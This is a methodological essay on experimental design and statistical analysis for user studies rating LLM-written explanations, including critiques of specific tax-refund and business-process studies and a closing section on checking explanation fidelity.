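Four models each answered the three applicants' questions, producing 12 explanations. Each participant read two cases, each with an explanation from a different model, and gave 48 ratings. Each explanation received about 21 sets of ratings.

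Granite and Llama each received 52 sets of ratings, while GPT-4o and Flan-UL2 each received 76. These counts are consistent with a design in which 52 people rated both Granite and Llama and 76 rated both GPT-4o and Flan-UL2, although other pairings could also produce them. The pairing matters because a generous rater raises the scores of both models they rate, which leaves the difference between those two models unaffected. When different people rate two models, the difference in scores may partly reflect how generous each group was.

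### What random assignment can establish

When researchers randomly assign participants to explanations, the groups differ only by chance in education, patience and attitudes to AI. If their ratings differ by more than chance can plausibly explain, the explanations caused the difference. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 user studies and included only experiments for this reason.

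The causal claim applies to the texts that participants read. Whether it generalizes to other texts from the same prompt and to other readers depends on how many texts the researchers tested and whom they recruited. Limonad and colleagues argue that their sample represents taxpayers because 97.7% of participants said they paid tax. But three-quarters of the sample had a graduate education, so the study could easily miss interpretability problems that less educated taxpayers would notice.

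It is safer to send everyone the same link and let the survey software assign the explanations at random than to have people send out different versions of the survey. In the tax-refund study, representatives of the project partners sent out the invitations and aimed for a roughly balanced random allocation. If one of them had sent one version to a university department and another to a software company, differences between the two workplaces could have looked like differences between models.

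The business-process study kept the same two groups for all three cases. If group 1 happened to contain more generous raters, the richer prompts would have looked better than they were for pizza and loans, and worse for parking fines. Randomly assigning people to new groups for each case would have kept one uneven split from affecting all three results.

The order of the questions can also affect the answers. Both teams asked about trust after participants had read the explanation, which may already have changed their trust. Researchers who want to treat trust as a background factor should ask about it before showing any explanations.

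### When to show the reference explanation

Showing participants a reference explanation turns the fidelity rating into a measure of agreement with one text. It also teaches them the answer, which can affect their ratings of interpretability. For example, someone who already knows that the tax office deducted an old debt may find even a dense paragraph about "an outstanding liability" easy to follow.

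One solution is to ask for ratings in two steps. Participants first read the model's explanation alone, as a real taxpayer would, and rate its clarity, compactness and comprehensibility. They then see the reference and rate completeness, soundness and causability. Some participants may try to keep their second ratings consistent with their first, but the first ratings will at least come from readers who don't yet know the answer.

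Researchers can also show the reference to a random half of the participants. The difference in perceived fidelity between the halves measures the reference's effect. A large drop, like the one for the invented reply about a missing receipt, would be a reason for a tax office not to send the explanation to anyone.

Checking the explanations beforehand, as Fahland and colleagues did, protects participants from gross errors. But if researchers replace bad explanations, they no longer test what the model normally writes. They should decide in advance which output to use, such as the first one, and report how many they rejected.

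### Why one explanation per prompt is too few

GPT-4 may write two different explanations from the same prompt. One may open with an unusually clear sentence or be twice as long as the other. In the business-process study, everyone in a group read the same explanation of a case, so an opening sentence that happened to be clear would have raised all their ratings. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the added facts from the effect of chance differences between the texts.

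The standard error of the difference between two conditions depends on both texts and raters:

standard error = √(2 × (text variance ÷ texts per condition + rater variance ÷ ratings per condition))

Suppose the text variance is 0.1, which means that average ratings of different texts from the same prompt typically stray about 0.3 points from their overall average. Suppose the rater variance is 1.0 and each person gives one rating. With one text per condition and an unlimited number of raters, the standard error is √(2 × 0.1), or 0.45. These are the results for other designs:

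| Texts per condition | Ratings per condition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 240 | 0.46 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.45 |
| 10 | 24 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 240 | 0.17 |

Spreading 24 ratings over ten texts gives a more precise estimate for the prompt than 240 ratings of one text. With one text per condition, a gap between conditions of less than 0.9 points (twice the standard error) could be due to which texts happened to be chosen, even with thousands of participants.

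The variance of 0.1 is an assumption. Neither study can provide an estimate, because neither tested more than one text per prompt.

The tax-refund study had three texts per model, one for each case. Under the same assumption, its standard error can't fall below √(2 × 0.1 ÷ 3), or 0.26. The average fidelity scores of Granite, Llama and GPT-4o were within 0.25 points of each other, so the study can't show which of the three is best.

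For future work, Limonad and colleagues recommend about 1,000 participants who each rate four to six texts. Their goal is different, though: they want to train a program to predict ratings. With the same 12 texts, this design would produce about 400 ratings per text but barely improve the comparison of models, because that requires more texts.

Researchers can test many texts by giving each participant only some of them. In *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles* (2024), language models summarised nine people's taste in films in three formats, producing 27 texts. Each of 150 participants read nine texts, three in each format and never two about the same person, which works out at 50 readings per text.

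A tax office could use a similar rotation for four models, A to D, and four cases:

| Version of the survey | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

Every participant rates each model once and reads about each case once. An easy case helps all four models equally, as long as each version goes to the same number of people. Repeating the rotation with new cases and participants, for a total of five sets of four cases, would give 20 texts per model. Asking about trust and curiosity only once would cut the survey from 96 statements to 78. The software should vary the order of the cases, since people may rate less carefully towards the end.

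### How many people to recruit

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% threshold for significance. For two separate groups, the smallest difference they can detect this reliably is roughly:

2.8 × √(1 ÷ people in group 1 + 1 ÷ people in group 2)

The result is in standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power. With groups of 24 and 23, the square root is 0.29 and the smallest detectable difference is about 0.8 standard deviations. For the fidelity of the pizza explanations, that is about 1 point on the 1-to-7 scale.

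Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations takes 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.4)² = 98 people per group, or about 200 in total. Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes four times as many, about 390 per group.

Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they find. If the true difference were 0.4, a study with 47 people would have just over a one-in-four chance of detecting it. To be significant, the estimate would have to be at least about 0.6, or 50% larger than the true difference.

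Asking each person to rate both versions requires fewer participants, because differences in how generously people rate cancel out. If people's two ratings correlate at 0.5, about 50 participants are enough to detect a difference of 0.4. But participants may notice what differs between the versions and guess what the researchers hope to find. A real taxpayer would also see only one letter, and might not notice an omission that is obvious when two letters are side by side.

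All these figures treat the texts as fixed. A study with 200 people and two explanations may have excellent power to show that one text is better than the other, but still provide very little evidence about the prompts that produced them.

### Two larger experiments

*Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2025) is a preregistered study that tested explanations of film recommendations on 759 people in the United States. Participants chose films they had seen from a list of ten, then received recommendations with no explanation, a generic explanation, or one that referred to the films they had chosen. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the texts beforehand, so participants in the same condition who chose the same films saw the same text.

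On a scale from 1 to 7, explanations that mentioned people's viewing history averaged 5.22 for transparency, trust and the ability to give feedback. Generic explanations averaged 4.90, and recommendations with no explanation averaged 4.87. Willingness to watch the film averaged 4.70 with viewing-history explanations, 4.31 with generic ones and 4.53 with no explanation, so generic explanations did worse than none. The differences were not significant for practical usefulness or for the combined measure of persuasiveness and satisfaction. A smaller experiment with 140 people and texts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar results.

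Feng and colleagues also interviewed 30 participants, who gave reasons that the ratings couldn't show. Some said comparisons with films they disliked helped them rule out a recommendation. Others found the enthusiasm "overly pushy".

That complaint points to a possible problem with the comparison. In the published examples, the generic texts are full of jokes, including one that describes *Interstellar* as "like a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness", while the texts that mention viewing history are more restrained. The experiment shows that one prompt worked better than the other, but the difference may be partly due to tone.

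The sample size also needs a better explanation. Feng and colleagues report needing at least 750 people for 95% power to detect an effect size of 0.1. For three separate groups, the usual calculation with those numbers gives about 1,550 people. They call the effect size "adjusted", so they may have allowed for people rating several films, but they don't explain how. A preregistered power calculation should include enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

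*Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention* (Leng, Liu and Ruiz, 2026) reports an even larger experiment, on restaurant recommendations. The researchers recruited 1,900 people through CloudResearch, a company that supplies survey participants, and kept 1,363. Participants answered on behalf of their closest friend, partly to discourage them from giving answers that made them look good. Each saw one of six restaurants, either with no explanation or with one of four kinds. One kind used a new recommendation system that gives a language model the restaurants and features that influenced the recommendation.

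| Basis of the explanation | People kept | Restaurant matches the friend's interests | Friend would try other recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 324 | 4.77 | 4.31 |
| Similar restaurants | 288 | 5.47 | 5.02 |
| Preferences of the friend's contacts | 266 | 5.48 | 4.97 |
| SHAP scores | 233 | 4.83 | 4.81 |
| The new system's own signals | 252 | 5.82 | 5.24 |

The new system's explanations did best on both questions. They also scored significantly higher than the SHAP-based ones for trust, persuasiveness and satisfaction, but not for transparency, effectiveness or efficiency.

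With six restaurants, each condition had six texts. If the text variance were again 0.1, the standard error of the difference between two conditions would be at least 0.18, so the new system's lead of 0.34 in relevance over the next best explanation could be due to the particular texts used. Its lead of 1.05 over no explanation is much too large to explain that way.

The survey's wording may also have favoured the new system. In the example that Leng and colleagues publish in full, participants first read that the friend's two favourite restaurants offered chicken wings, bike parking and a casual atmosphere, and suited both lunch and dinner. The new system's explanation cited all of these features. The SHAP-based explanation mentioned the casual atmosphere, but otherwise cited features such as free WiFi and a lively bar. Participants may have thought the new system's explanation fitted the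 friend better because it repeated what they had just read.

### Controls for length and empty content

A score of 5 out of 7 means little without a comparison. In the film experiment, people who received no explanation still gave an average of 4.87 on statements such as "The text helps me to understand what the recommendation is based on." Explanations that mentioned viewing history averaged 5.22, only 0.35 higher. A researcher who had tested only those explanations might have been impressed by a score that mostly had nothing to do with them.

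Comparing users who see an explanation with users who see none measures the total effect of adding one. It can't show whether the content mattered, because people may simply appreciate being given an explanation. Testing the effect of the content requires another group that sees an empty explanation, which sounds like a reason but contains no new information.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen used empty explanations as a control in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a study of 189 people learning when to claim a US state pension. One empty explanation was only that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The real one was that the person had a long lifespan and should file later to get larger monthly payments. Satisfaction with the AI agent was equivalent for both kinds, to within half a point out of 7, even though people who read the empty explanations made larger errors on a later test.

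Shymanski and colleagues also asked whether the explanations had helped participants understand the task. Real explanations scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher, but the difference wasn't significant. With 63 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.5 standard deviations or more, so an explanation's content may still affect these ratings.

A study of fidelity needs the same control, because participants should give an empty explanation a low rating on a statement such as "the explanation provides the reasons." For the refund that was $100 short, the real explanation could be "Your refund was $100 lower than expected because we found an unpaid debt of $100 from an earlier year and deducted it from the $640 we had calculated." The empty one could be "Your refund was $100 lower than expected because the final amount that we paid after processing your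 application was $100 less than the amount you had been expecting."

Both sentences have 28 words, so length can't explain a difference in ratings. If readers rate the empty sentence as high for causability as the other one, the scale isn't measuring causability in these readers.

Researchers also need to account for length in ordinary comparisons. In the business-process study, the richer prompts may have led GPT-4 to write longer explanations, and readers may have rated them lower for their length. Researchers testing whether causal content is harder to understand should keep length the same across explanations, but a company testing the overall effect of adding facts to a prompt can let it vary, because the extra length is part of that effect.

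A word limit isn't enough to make explanations similar in length. The tax-refund study set a limit, but Flan-UL2's replies were still much shorter than the others. Leng and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison, with explanations of 60 to 68 words in their main example.

### Who answers, and who gets excluded

Online panels make larger samples affordable, but many responses are unusable. Feng and colleagues kept 759 of 1,401 completed surveys. They excluded people who failed attention checks, answered in less than about six seconds, or admitted to answering at random. They had listed these rules in advance, so they couldn't choose exclusions that improved the results.

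Exclusions can undo random assignment if they affect the groups differently. Leng and colleagues' total of 1,900 people averages 380 per condition. If each condition started with 380, they excluded 15% of the people who saw no explanation but 39% of those who saw the SHAP-based one. The people left in the SHAP group may have been more patient, or more interested in restaurants. The remaining groups were similar in age, gender, race, years of using Yelp and interest in new restaurants, which is reassuring, but these characteristics don't show how carefully people read. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by running attention checks before assigning people to conditions.

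Participants may also ask a language model to fill in the survey for them. Attention checks are a poor defence against this, because a model can follow an instruction such as "select Neutral" at least as well as an inattentive person can. Feng, Leng, Shymanski and their colleagues all used attention checks, but none of them describes a test for AI-written answers, so we can't tell from their results how common such answers were.

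If 20% of responses came from models that gave both explanations the same rating, a real difference of 0.5 points would shrink to 0.4, and the study would need about 56% more people to detect it. Models that consistently rated one explanation higher would be worse, because the study could report a clear result that reflected the models' ratings rather than readers'.

Survey software can record pasted text and implausibly regular timing, though participants who cheat carefully can avoid both. A stronger check is to run part of the study in person, for example with visitors to a tax office, and see whether the explanations differ by a similar amount as they do online. Short interviews with a random subset of participants, like the 30 in the film study, can also help confirm that real people read the texts.

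## Analysing the ratings

Both teams averaged the ratings into one score per construct, then tested whether the scores differed between explanations. But they relied on tests that can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of a reader's trust.

### The plain comparisons

Fahland and colleagues first compared the two groups in each case with an *analysis of variance* (ANOVA). This test produces a number called F, which is larger when the difference between groups is larger relative to the spread of ratings within them. The p-value is the probability of getting an F at least that large if the groups don't really differ.

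The table compares explanations from the richer prompt, which contained extra facts about the process, with those from the leaner one. The intervals are rough estimates based on the published standard errors.

| Construct | Case | Leaner prompt | Richer prompt | Difference | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Pizza delivery | 3.86 | 4.44 | +0.58 | −0.2 to 1.3 | .12 |
| Fidelity | Parking fines | 3.23 | 3.71 | +0.48 | −0.1 to 1.1 | .107 |
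| Fidelity | Loan approval | 3.62 | 4.05 | +0.43 | −0.2 to 1.0 | .16 |
| Interpretability | Pizza delivery | 4.16 | 3.98 | −0.18 | −0.7 to 0.4 | .51 |
| Interpretability | Parking fines | 3.63 | 2.56 | −1.07 | −1.6 to −0.5 | under .001 |
| Interpretability | Loan approval | 3.25 | 3.31 | +0.06 | −0.6 to 0.7 | .81 |

Only one of the six differences is significant. The explanation of the slow parking fines scored more than a point lower for interpretability when the prompt included causal links.

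The fidelity results are inconclusive. Each interval runs from a slight loss to a gain of a point or more, so the extra facts may have helped a lot or not at all.

### Why the adjusted results don't show six effects

Fahland and colleagues then ran an *analysis of covariance* (ANCOVA), which compares the groups after allowing for differences in trust and curiosity. They report that all six effects became significant, including the effect on the fidelity of the pizza explanations (F(3,44) = 7.60, p < .001).

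The first number in the brackets is the number of estimated effects that the test covers. Comparing two groups takes only one, and the other two here are trust and curiosity. The test therefore checks whether group, trust and curiosity *together* predict the ratings. If trust predicts them strongly, the result will be significant even when the two explanations are equally good.

In the loan case, the two groups' average interpretability ratings after the adjustment were 3.27 and 3.31, a difference of 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Fahland and colleagues nevertheless report F(3,44) = 10.56 and an eta squared of 0.424, which they describe as a substantial effect. This eta squared is misleading as a measure of the difference between the groups, because it is the share of the variation in ratings that all three predictors explain together. Trust alone had an eta squared of 0.42.

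They also write that the effect on interpretability in the parking case became 15% stronger after the adjustment, because eta squared rose from 0.254 to 0.407. But 0.254 is for the group difference alone and 0.407 is for the whole model, so the increase is the extra variance explained by trust and curiosity.

The published adjusted averages and standard errors allow an approximate test of the group difference itself:

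t ≈ difference between the adjusted averages ÷ √(standard error 1² + standard error 2²)

For the fidelity of the pizza explanations, this is (4.46 − 3.84) ÷ √(0.22² + 0.22²), or about 2.0. With this sample, t has to exceed about 2.02 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. These are the approximate results, ignoring the sign of t:

| Case | Adjusted difference in fidelity | t | Adjusted difference in interpretability | t |
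|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza delivery | +0.62 | 2.0 | −0.12 | 0.5 |
| Parking fines | +0.31 | 1.1 | −1.28 | 5.2 |
| Loan approval | +0.37 | 1.9 | −0.04 | 0.2 |

The parking result for interpretability is still the only clear one. The pizza result for fidelity is so close to the threshold that rounding in the published figures could put it on either side. The formula also makes t slightly too large if the groups differed in trust or curiosity.

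Adjusting for a covariate can still be useful, because it removes some of the noise. In the loan case, the standard error of each group's fidelity score fell from 0.21 to 0.14. Without the adjustment, the researchers would have needed more than twice as many participants for the same precision. The adjustment is only safe when the explanation can't have changed the covariate.

### Which of the four models did better?

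The tax-refund study has the same problem. Limonad and colleagues report F(7,248) = 48.41 for fidelity and 36.87 for interpretability, and conclude that the choice of language model had a significant effect on both. Comparing four language models takes only three of the seven degrees of freedom. The other four are for trust, curiosity, digital literacy and expertise in business processes, so these F values test all the predictors together, not the choice of language model alone.

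Without the covariates, the published averages and standard deviations give an approximate F(3,252) of 9.8 for fidelity, with p under .001, and 1.3 for interpretability, with p around .26. The choice of model accounts for about 10% of the variation in fidelity scores and less than 2% of the variation in interpretability scores. (This calculation treats all 256 sets of ratings as independent.)

| Model | Fidelity | Fidelity, adjusted | Interpretability | Interpretability, adjusted |
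|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 4.81 | 4.81 | 4.54 | 4.55 |
| Llama | 5.05 | 4.95 | 4.44 | 4.35 |
| GPT-4o | 4.93 | 4.85 | 4.44 | 4.37 |
| Flan-UL2 | 4.04 | 4.18 | 4.17 | 4.30 |

Limonad and colleagues also tested *contrasts*, which compare specific models and are much more useful to someone choosing between them. The best and worst models differed clearly for fidelity (p < .001) and only weakly for interpretability (p < .1). The paper describes these as the only significant differences, but there seem to be others, because the adjusted averages for Granite and GPT-4o are also roughly four to five standard errors above Flan-UL2's for fidelity.

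The already weak result for interpretability is weaker than it looks, because picking the best and worst of four models after seeing their scores will nearly always show a gap. Even if the models were equally good and their averages equally precise, the expected gap would be about 1.5 standard errors, compared with the observed gap of about 1.8 between Granite and Flan-UL2.

If an agency weights fidelity and interpretability equally, Llama ranks first on the unadjusted averages (4.74) and Granite ranks third (4.67). After the adjustment, Granite ranks first (4.68) and Llama drops to 4.65. In this study, the ratings are a good reason to avoid Flan-UL2's explanations but no basis for choosing among the other three models.

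### A covariate is not a moderator

Trust was by far the strongest predictor in the tax-refund study. Its eta squared was 0.51 for fidelity and 0.485 for interpretability, so it explained about half of the variation that the other predictors left unexplained. The figures for curiosity were 0.024 and 0.019. In the business-process study, trust was significantly related to both ratings in all three cases, with an eta squared between 0.11 and 0.54.

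Fahland and colleagues go further and conclude that trust and curiosity *moderate* the effect of the added facts. They warn that the gain in fidelity may disappear entirely when a user has little trust in the model. Neither claim follows from their analysis, though it would be useful to know if they were true, because a company could then skip the extra facts for sceptical users.

Trust moderates the effect if the added facts help trusting readers more, or less, than sceptical ones. These invented fidelity ratings show the difference:

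| Reader's trust | No moderation: leaner | No moderation: richer | Moderation: leaner | Moderation: richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 5.5 |

In both patterns, trusting readers give higher ratings than sceptical readers, and the richer prompt raises ratings by 0.5 points on average. Without moderation, the increase is 0.5 for both groups, whereas with moderation it is 0.1 for sceptical readers and 0.9 for trusting readers.

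To tell these patterns apart, the analysis needs an interaction term, which multiplies the two predictors:

rating = a + b × richer prompt + c × trust + d × (richer prompt × trust) + error

"Richer prompt" is 1 for people who read the explanation from the richer prompt and 0 for everyone else. The number d is how much the benefit of the richer prompt changes with each point of trust. It is 0 in the first pattern and 0.2 in the second. An ordinary ANCOVA leaves out the term containing d, so it assumes no moderation. Neither team reports testing for an interaction with trust or curiosity.

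*Fairness perceptions of AI use by tax administration* tested whether people considered it fairer for AI or human auditors to select tax returns for fraud checks. Attitudes to AI and trust in the administration explained most of the variation in the ratings. The study also found two small interactions involving trust. A larger role for AI made the process seem fairer, but less so among people who already trusted the administration. Researchers could not have inferred this difference from the strong overall relationship between trust and the ratings.

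Interactions are hard to detect in small samples. If half the participants are trusting and half are sceptical, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' effects is about twice that of the overall effect. For the fidelity of the pizza explanations, it would be about 0.75 points, so the richer prompt would have had to raise ratings by about 1.5 points more in one group than in the other for the difference to be significant.

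A significant interaction still wouldn't show that making people more trusting would change how much the extra facts help them. Bansak (2017), in *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators*, reserves the term "causal moderation" for cases where intervening on the third variable would change the treatment's effect. Trusting readers may also know more about language models, and that knowledge, rather than their trust, may help them use the extra facts. Since nobody assigned trust at random, researchers would have to measure and adjust for such differences.

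### When the explanation changes the reader's trust

Both teams asked about trust after people had read the explanation, so the answers may not reflect an attitude people already had. One statement in the business-process study was "I have confidence in the explanations generated by the LLM tool." Reading a false explanation of a missing $100 will probably make a taxpayer disagree with that statement.

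Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) warn that researchers often distort their results by controlling for variables that the experiment itself could have changed (*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*). Suppose a better letter from the tax office raises both perceived fidelity and trust by 1 point, and that among people who read the same letter, each extra point of trust goes with 0.6 points of fidelity. Controlling for trust would then reduce the letter's estimated effect on perceived fidelity from 1 point to 0.4.

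The adjustment also undermines random assignment, because it compares people with the same trust *after* reading. Someone who reports a trust of 5 after a bad letter may have started at 6, while someone who reports a 5 after a good letter may have started at 4. The first person would then be more trusting by nature and may rate everything more generously, which would inflate the bad letter's ratings relative to the good letter's.

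The tax-refund results suggest that this may have happened. The gap in fidelity between GPT-4o and Flan-UL2 was 0.90 points before the adjustment and 0.67 after it. The published counts are consistent with the same 76 people having rated both models, but don't prove it. If they did, stable differences between people can't explain the change, so people must have answered the questions about trust or curiosity differently after reading GPT-4o's explanations than after reading Flan-UL2's. Limonad and colleagues published the data needed to check this.

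Trust's eta squared of 0.51 is also hard to interpret, because trust and the ratings may affect each other and a halo effect may raise both. Part of the relationship may also come from asking nearly the same question twice, since the statement about confidence in the explanations is very similar to one about soundness.

Asking about trust first would solve this, but a participant who has just answered three questions about whether language models are reliable may read the next explanation more suspiciously. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, analyse this trade-off for three designs: asking before, asking after, and randomising the order for each participant. For each design, they work out the range of interactions compatible with the data, and their R package `prepost` does the calculation.

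For most studies of explanations, it is better to ask users about matters such as trust before showing them the explanations. Political scientists who compared different timings found similar effects, so priming may often be a small problem. Researchers can also separate the questions from the explanations, for instance by asking them in a short survey a few days earlier.

If researchers asked about trust only afterwards, they should analyse it as an outcome. That would also suit the tax-refund study's purpose, since Limonad and colleagues care about explanations partly because they expect good ones to increase trust.

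Excluding participants raises the same concern. Montgomery and colleagues list dropping observations among the common ways to distort an experiment. Fahland and colleagues left out two people whose ratings hardly varied, but someone like that may have ticked 4 throughout because the explanation was confusing.

### Several ratings from the same person

The tax-refund study collected 256 sets of ratings from 128 people, but the analysis treats them as if they came from 256 people. The two sets from each person are not independent.

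Ignoring which ratings came from the same person can make a result look stronger or weaker than it is. If the same 76 people rated GPT-4o and Flan-UL2, each person's general tendency to rate high or low cancels out of the comparison. With a correlation of 0.5 between their two fidelity scores, the standard error of the unadjusted gap would fall from 0.21 to 0.15. An analysis that treats the scores as independent would use 0.21 and so overstate the uncertainty about the gap.

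The ordinary analysis overstates the evidence about trust. A person's trust probably changes little between two explanations, so their second answer adds little evidence about how trust relates to the ratings. In the worst case it adds none, and the F statistic of 258 for trust and fidelity should be about half as large, which would still be highly significant.

A *mixed model* handles both problems by including a separate term for each source of variation:

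rating = effect of the model + effect of the case + person + text + error

The person term is how far someone's ratings tend to be above or below average. The text term is how far one explanation's ratings tend to be above or below what its model typically gets on that case. Including the text term matters because the 12 texts in the study are only a sample of what the models can write.

Including the text term makes the comparison of models much less certain. Four models and three cases provide (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 independent pieces of information about how much texts vary, compared with the 248 in the published test. To be statistically significant, a difference has to exceed about 2.4 standard errors instead of 2.0, and the standard errors are also larger.

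Limonad and colleagues mention mixed models only as a future improvement to a program that predicts people's ratings, but their main comparison needs them just as much.

The business-process study tested each case separately, so each test used one set of ratings per person. Analysing the three cases together would need a mixed model, because the same 47 people rated all three.

### Do extra facts make explanations harder to understand?

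None of the three cases convincingly shows a trade-off, which would require both higher perceived fidelity and lower perceived interpretability. Fahland and colleagues, however, write that this pattern "stands out across all three domains".

The only clear loss in interpretability is in the parking case, which also has the smallest gain in fidelity after the adjustment (t ≈ 1.1). For the loans, interpretability was 0.06 points higher with the richer prompt and became 0.04 points lower only after adjusting for trust and curiosity. Without the parking case, the average unadjusted loss is 0.06 points.

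Together, the three differences are stronger evidence of a gain in fidelity than each test alone, because all are positive and similar in size. By a rough calculation, their average of 0.50 points is 2.6 standard errors above zero if people's ratings in different cases are unrelated, and 3.1 if they correlate at 0.5. One unusually generous group can't easily explain the pattern, since neither group read the richer version in all three cases. The calculation was not planned in advance and applies only to the six texts that people read.

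The average gain in fidelity also depends on group 2 having read the explanation with causal links in the parking case, and the preprint is inconsistent about which group read it. If it was group 1, the causal links lowered fidelity by 0.48 points in that case and raised interpretability by 1.07. The average gain in fidelity would then fall to 0.18 points, less than one standard error, and the study's only clear result would be that causal links made an explanation easier to understand.

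The preprint contains other errors that affect anyone who wants to reuse its numbers:

- In the table of averages for each dimension, two pizza-delivery rows repeat the loan-approval rows. The three interpretability rows differ, so the repeated rows must be for fidelity. The loan rows fit the overall loan scores, but the pizza rows need checking against the raw ratings.
- The second number in the brackets after F should be 45 for the plain tests and 43 for the adjusted ones, because the table lists 47 people. The preprint gives 46 and 44. The published eta squared values fit 45 and 43, so this is probably a reporting slip.
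- The text gives an eta squared of 0.0542 for the plain comparison of fidelity in the loan case, while the table gives 0.042. Only the table's figure fits the reported F.

Readers should check the journal version before citing any of these figures. The original survey forms would show which group read which parking explanation, the most important detail to check.

Fahland and colleagues also describe their results as an interaction between fidelity and interpretability. Even a statistically significant interaction would not by itself show a trade-off. If extra facts raised fidelity by 0.8 points and interpretability by 0.2, there would be an interaction but no trade-off, because both improved.

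The tax-refund study doesn't show a trade-off between fidelity and interpretability across models either. Flan-UL2 wrote the shortest explanations and scored lowest on both. The models differed in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of adding facts to a prompt.

### A plan for the analysis

Suppose a tax office compares four models with the rotating design described earlier, in which each participant rates one explanation from each model, each about a different case. Before collecting any ratings, the researchers should write down their planned analysis and decide how large a difference would affect the choice of model, such as 0.3 points.

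They can ask about trust once, before the first explanation, and then fit this model separately for fidelity and interpretability (in the notation of lme4, an R package for mixed models):

`fidelity ~ model + position + trust_before + (1 | person) + (1 | case) + (1 | text)`

"Position" is whether the rater read the explanation first, second, third or fourth. The terms in brackets allow for generous raters, difficult cases and unusually good or bad texts.

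The researchers should report the differences between models as the main results, each with a confidence interval. Four models make six pairs, so the researchers should correct for testing six differences at once. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by six, which gives about 0.8%. The overall F statistic doesn't help anyone choose a model, so the researchers can leave it out.

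Researchers who expect trust to matter more for some models than for others can add `model:trust_before` to the formula. They should recruit enough people to detect that interaction, and report it even if it isn't significant.

The office could test for a trade-off by comparing a prompt that has few facts with one that has more, in the same way and with many texts from each. It would conclude that there is a trade-off only if adding facts gives an interval wholly above zero for the change in fidelity and wholly below zero for the change in interpretability. Suppose fidelity rises by 0.45 points, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.75, and interpretability falls by 0.10, with an interval for the change from −0.35 to 0.15. The extra facts probably made the explanations seem more faithful, although the gain may be smaller than the 0.3 points that the office cares about. The loss of interpretability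 could be zero or slightly more than 0.3, so the office would need more texts before deciding whether the facts were worth including.

Finally, the researchers should repeat the analysis without trust and with every excluded participant put back. If the preferred model changes, as it did from Llama to Granite, they should report both results. They should also publish the individual ratings, labelled by person, text and condition, so that others can repeat the analysis.

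## Checking perceived fidelity against actual fidelity

High fidelity ratings are desirable only if the explanations are accurate, which researchers have to check separately. The method depends on what the model was explaining. If the model composed an explanation from facts in the prompt, researchers can compare the text with those facts. If it put another system's output into words, such as the SHAP scores of a forecasting program, they have to check that the text matches the scores and that the scores match the program's behaviour. If it explained its own answer, nobody has a list of the correct reasons, so researchers have to test the explanation by changing something and observing how the model responds.

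### Counting supported and missing claims

The facts extracted for the parking-fines case include six that an explanation of the delays could use:

1. The office calls the tow truck after submitting the extended fine.
2. The timing of the fine has no causal effect on the timing of the tow truck.
3. Filling out the hazardous circumstances has an importance score of 0.9.
4. The choice of towing company has a score of 0.6.
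5. The driver's credits have a score of 0.2.
6. The region in the city has a score of 0.1.

Suppose a model writes this explanation: "The description of the hazard is the best predictor of the delay, followed by the choice of towing company. The office calls the tow truck after submitting the fine, and cannot call it any earlier. Fines also take longer at weekends."

Researchers split the text into claims and compare each one with the facts:

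| Claim | Result | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| The description of the hazard is the best predictor | Supported | 3 |
| The choice of towing company is the next best | Supported | 4 |
| The office calls the tow truck after submitting the fine | Supported | 1 |
| The office cannot call the tow truck earlier | Contradicted | 2 |
| Fines take longer at weekends | Not in the facts | None |

The facts support three of the five claims, so precision is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60. The text contains three of the six facts, so recall is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50.

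Precision and recall both depend on the researcher's judgement. Splitting "the best predictor" into two claims (it predicts the delay, and nothing predicts it better) and doing the same for the towing company would give a precision of 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71. Leaving out the two facts with very low importance scores would raise recall to 0.75. Researchers should write the rules for splitting claims and choosing facts before they read any explanations, and have two people apply them independently.

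Researchers should report contradicted claims separately from unsupported ones. For example, an explanation might claim without evidence that fines take longer at weekends, and this may still be true. But if it claims that the tow truck has to wait for the fine when the evidence shows otherwise, a manager who believes it will miss an easy way to save time.

Precision measures agreement with the supplied facts, which may be wrong. If the algorithm had missed a real causal link between the fine and the tow truck, the contradicted claim would be true. In a simulated process, researchers can check this because they wrote the rules that produced the delays, but a tax office would have to check the applicant's file.

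Precision is the closest counterpart to perceived soundness, and recall to perceived completeness, so researchers could test whether more precise texts receive higher soundness ratings. With only 12 texts, as in the tax-refund study, they would learn very little, because a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8. A more efficient test is to put known errors into some copies of a text and measure how far the ratings fall.

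### Testing a model's account of its own answer

Agarwal and colleagues imagined a model that cited a patient's blood count but had relied on the day of the appointment. To detect this, researchers could submit the patient's record twice, changing only the appointment day from Monday to Friday. If the predicted risk changes and the explanation still mentions only the blood count, it has left out a factor that affected the prediction. Researchers could also change the blood count to a normal value. If the prediction stays the same, the blood count may not have mattered, although a patient with several other warning signs might be at high risk either way.

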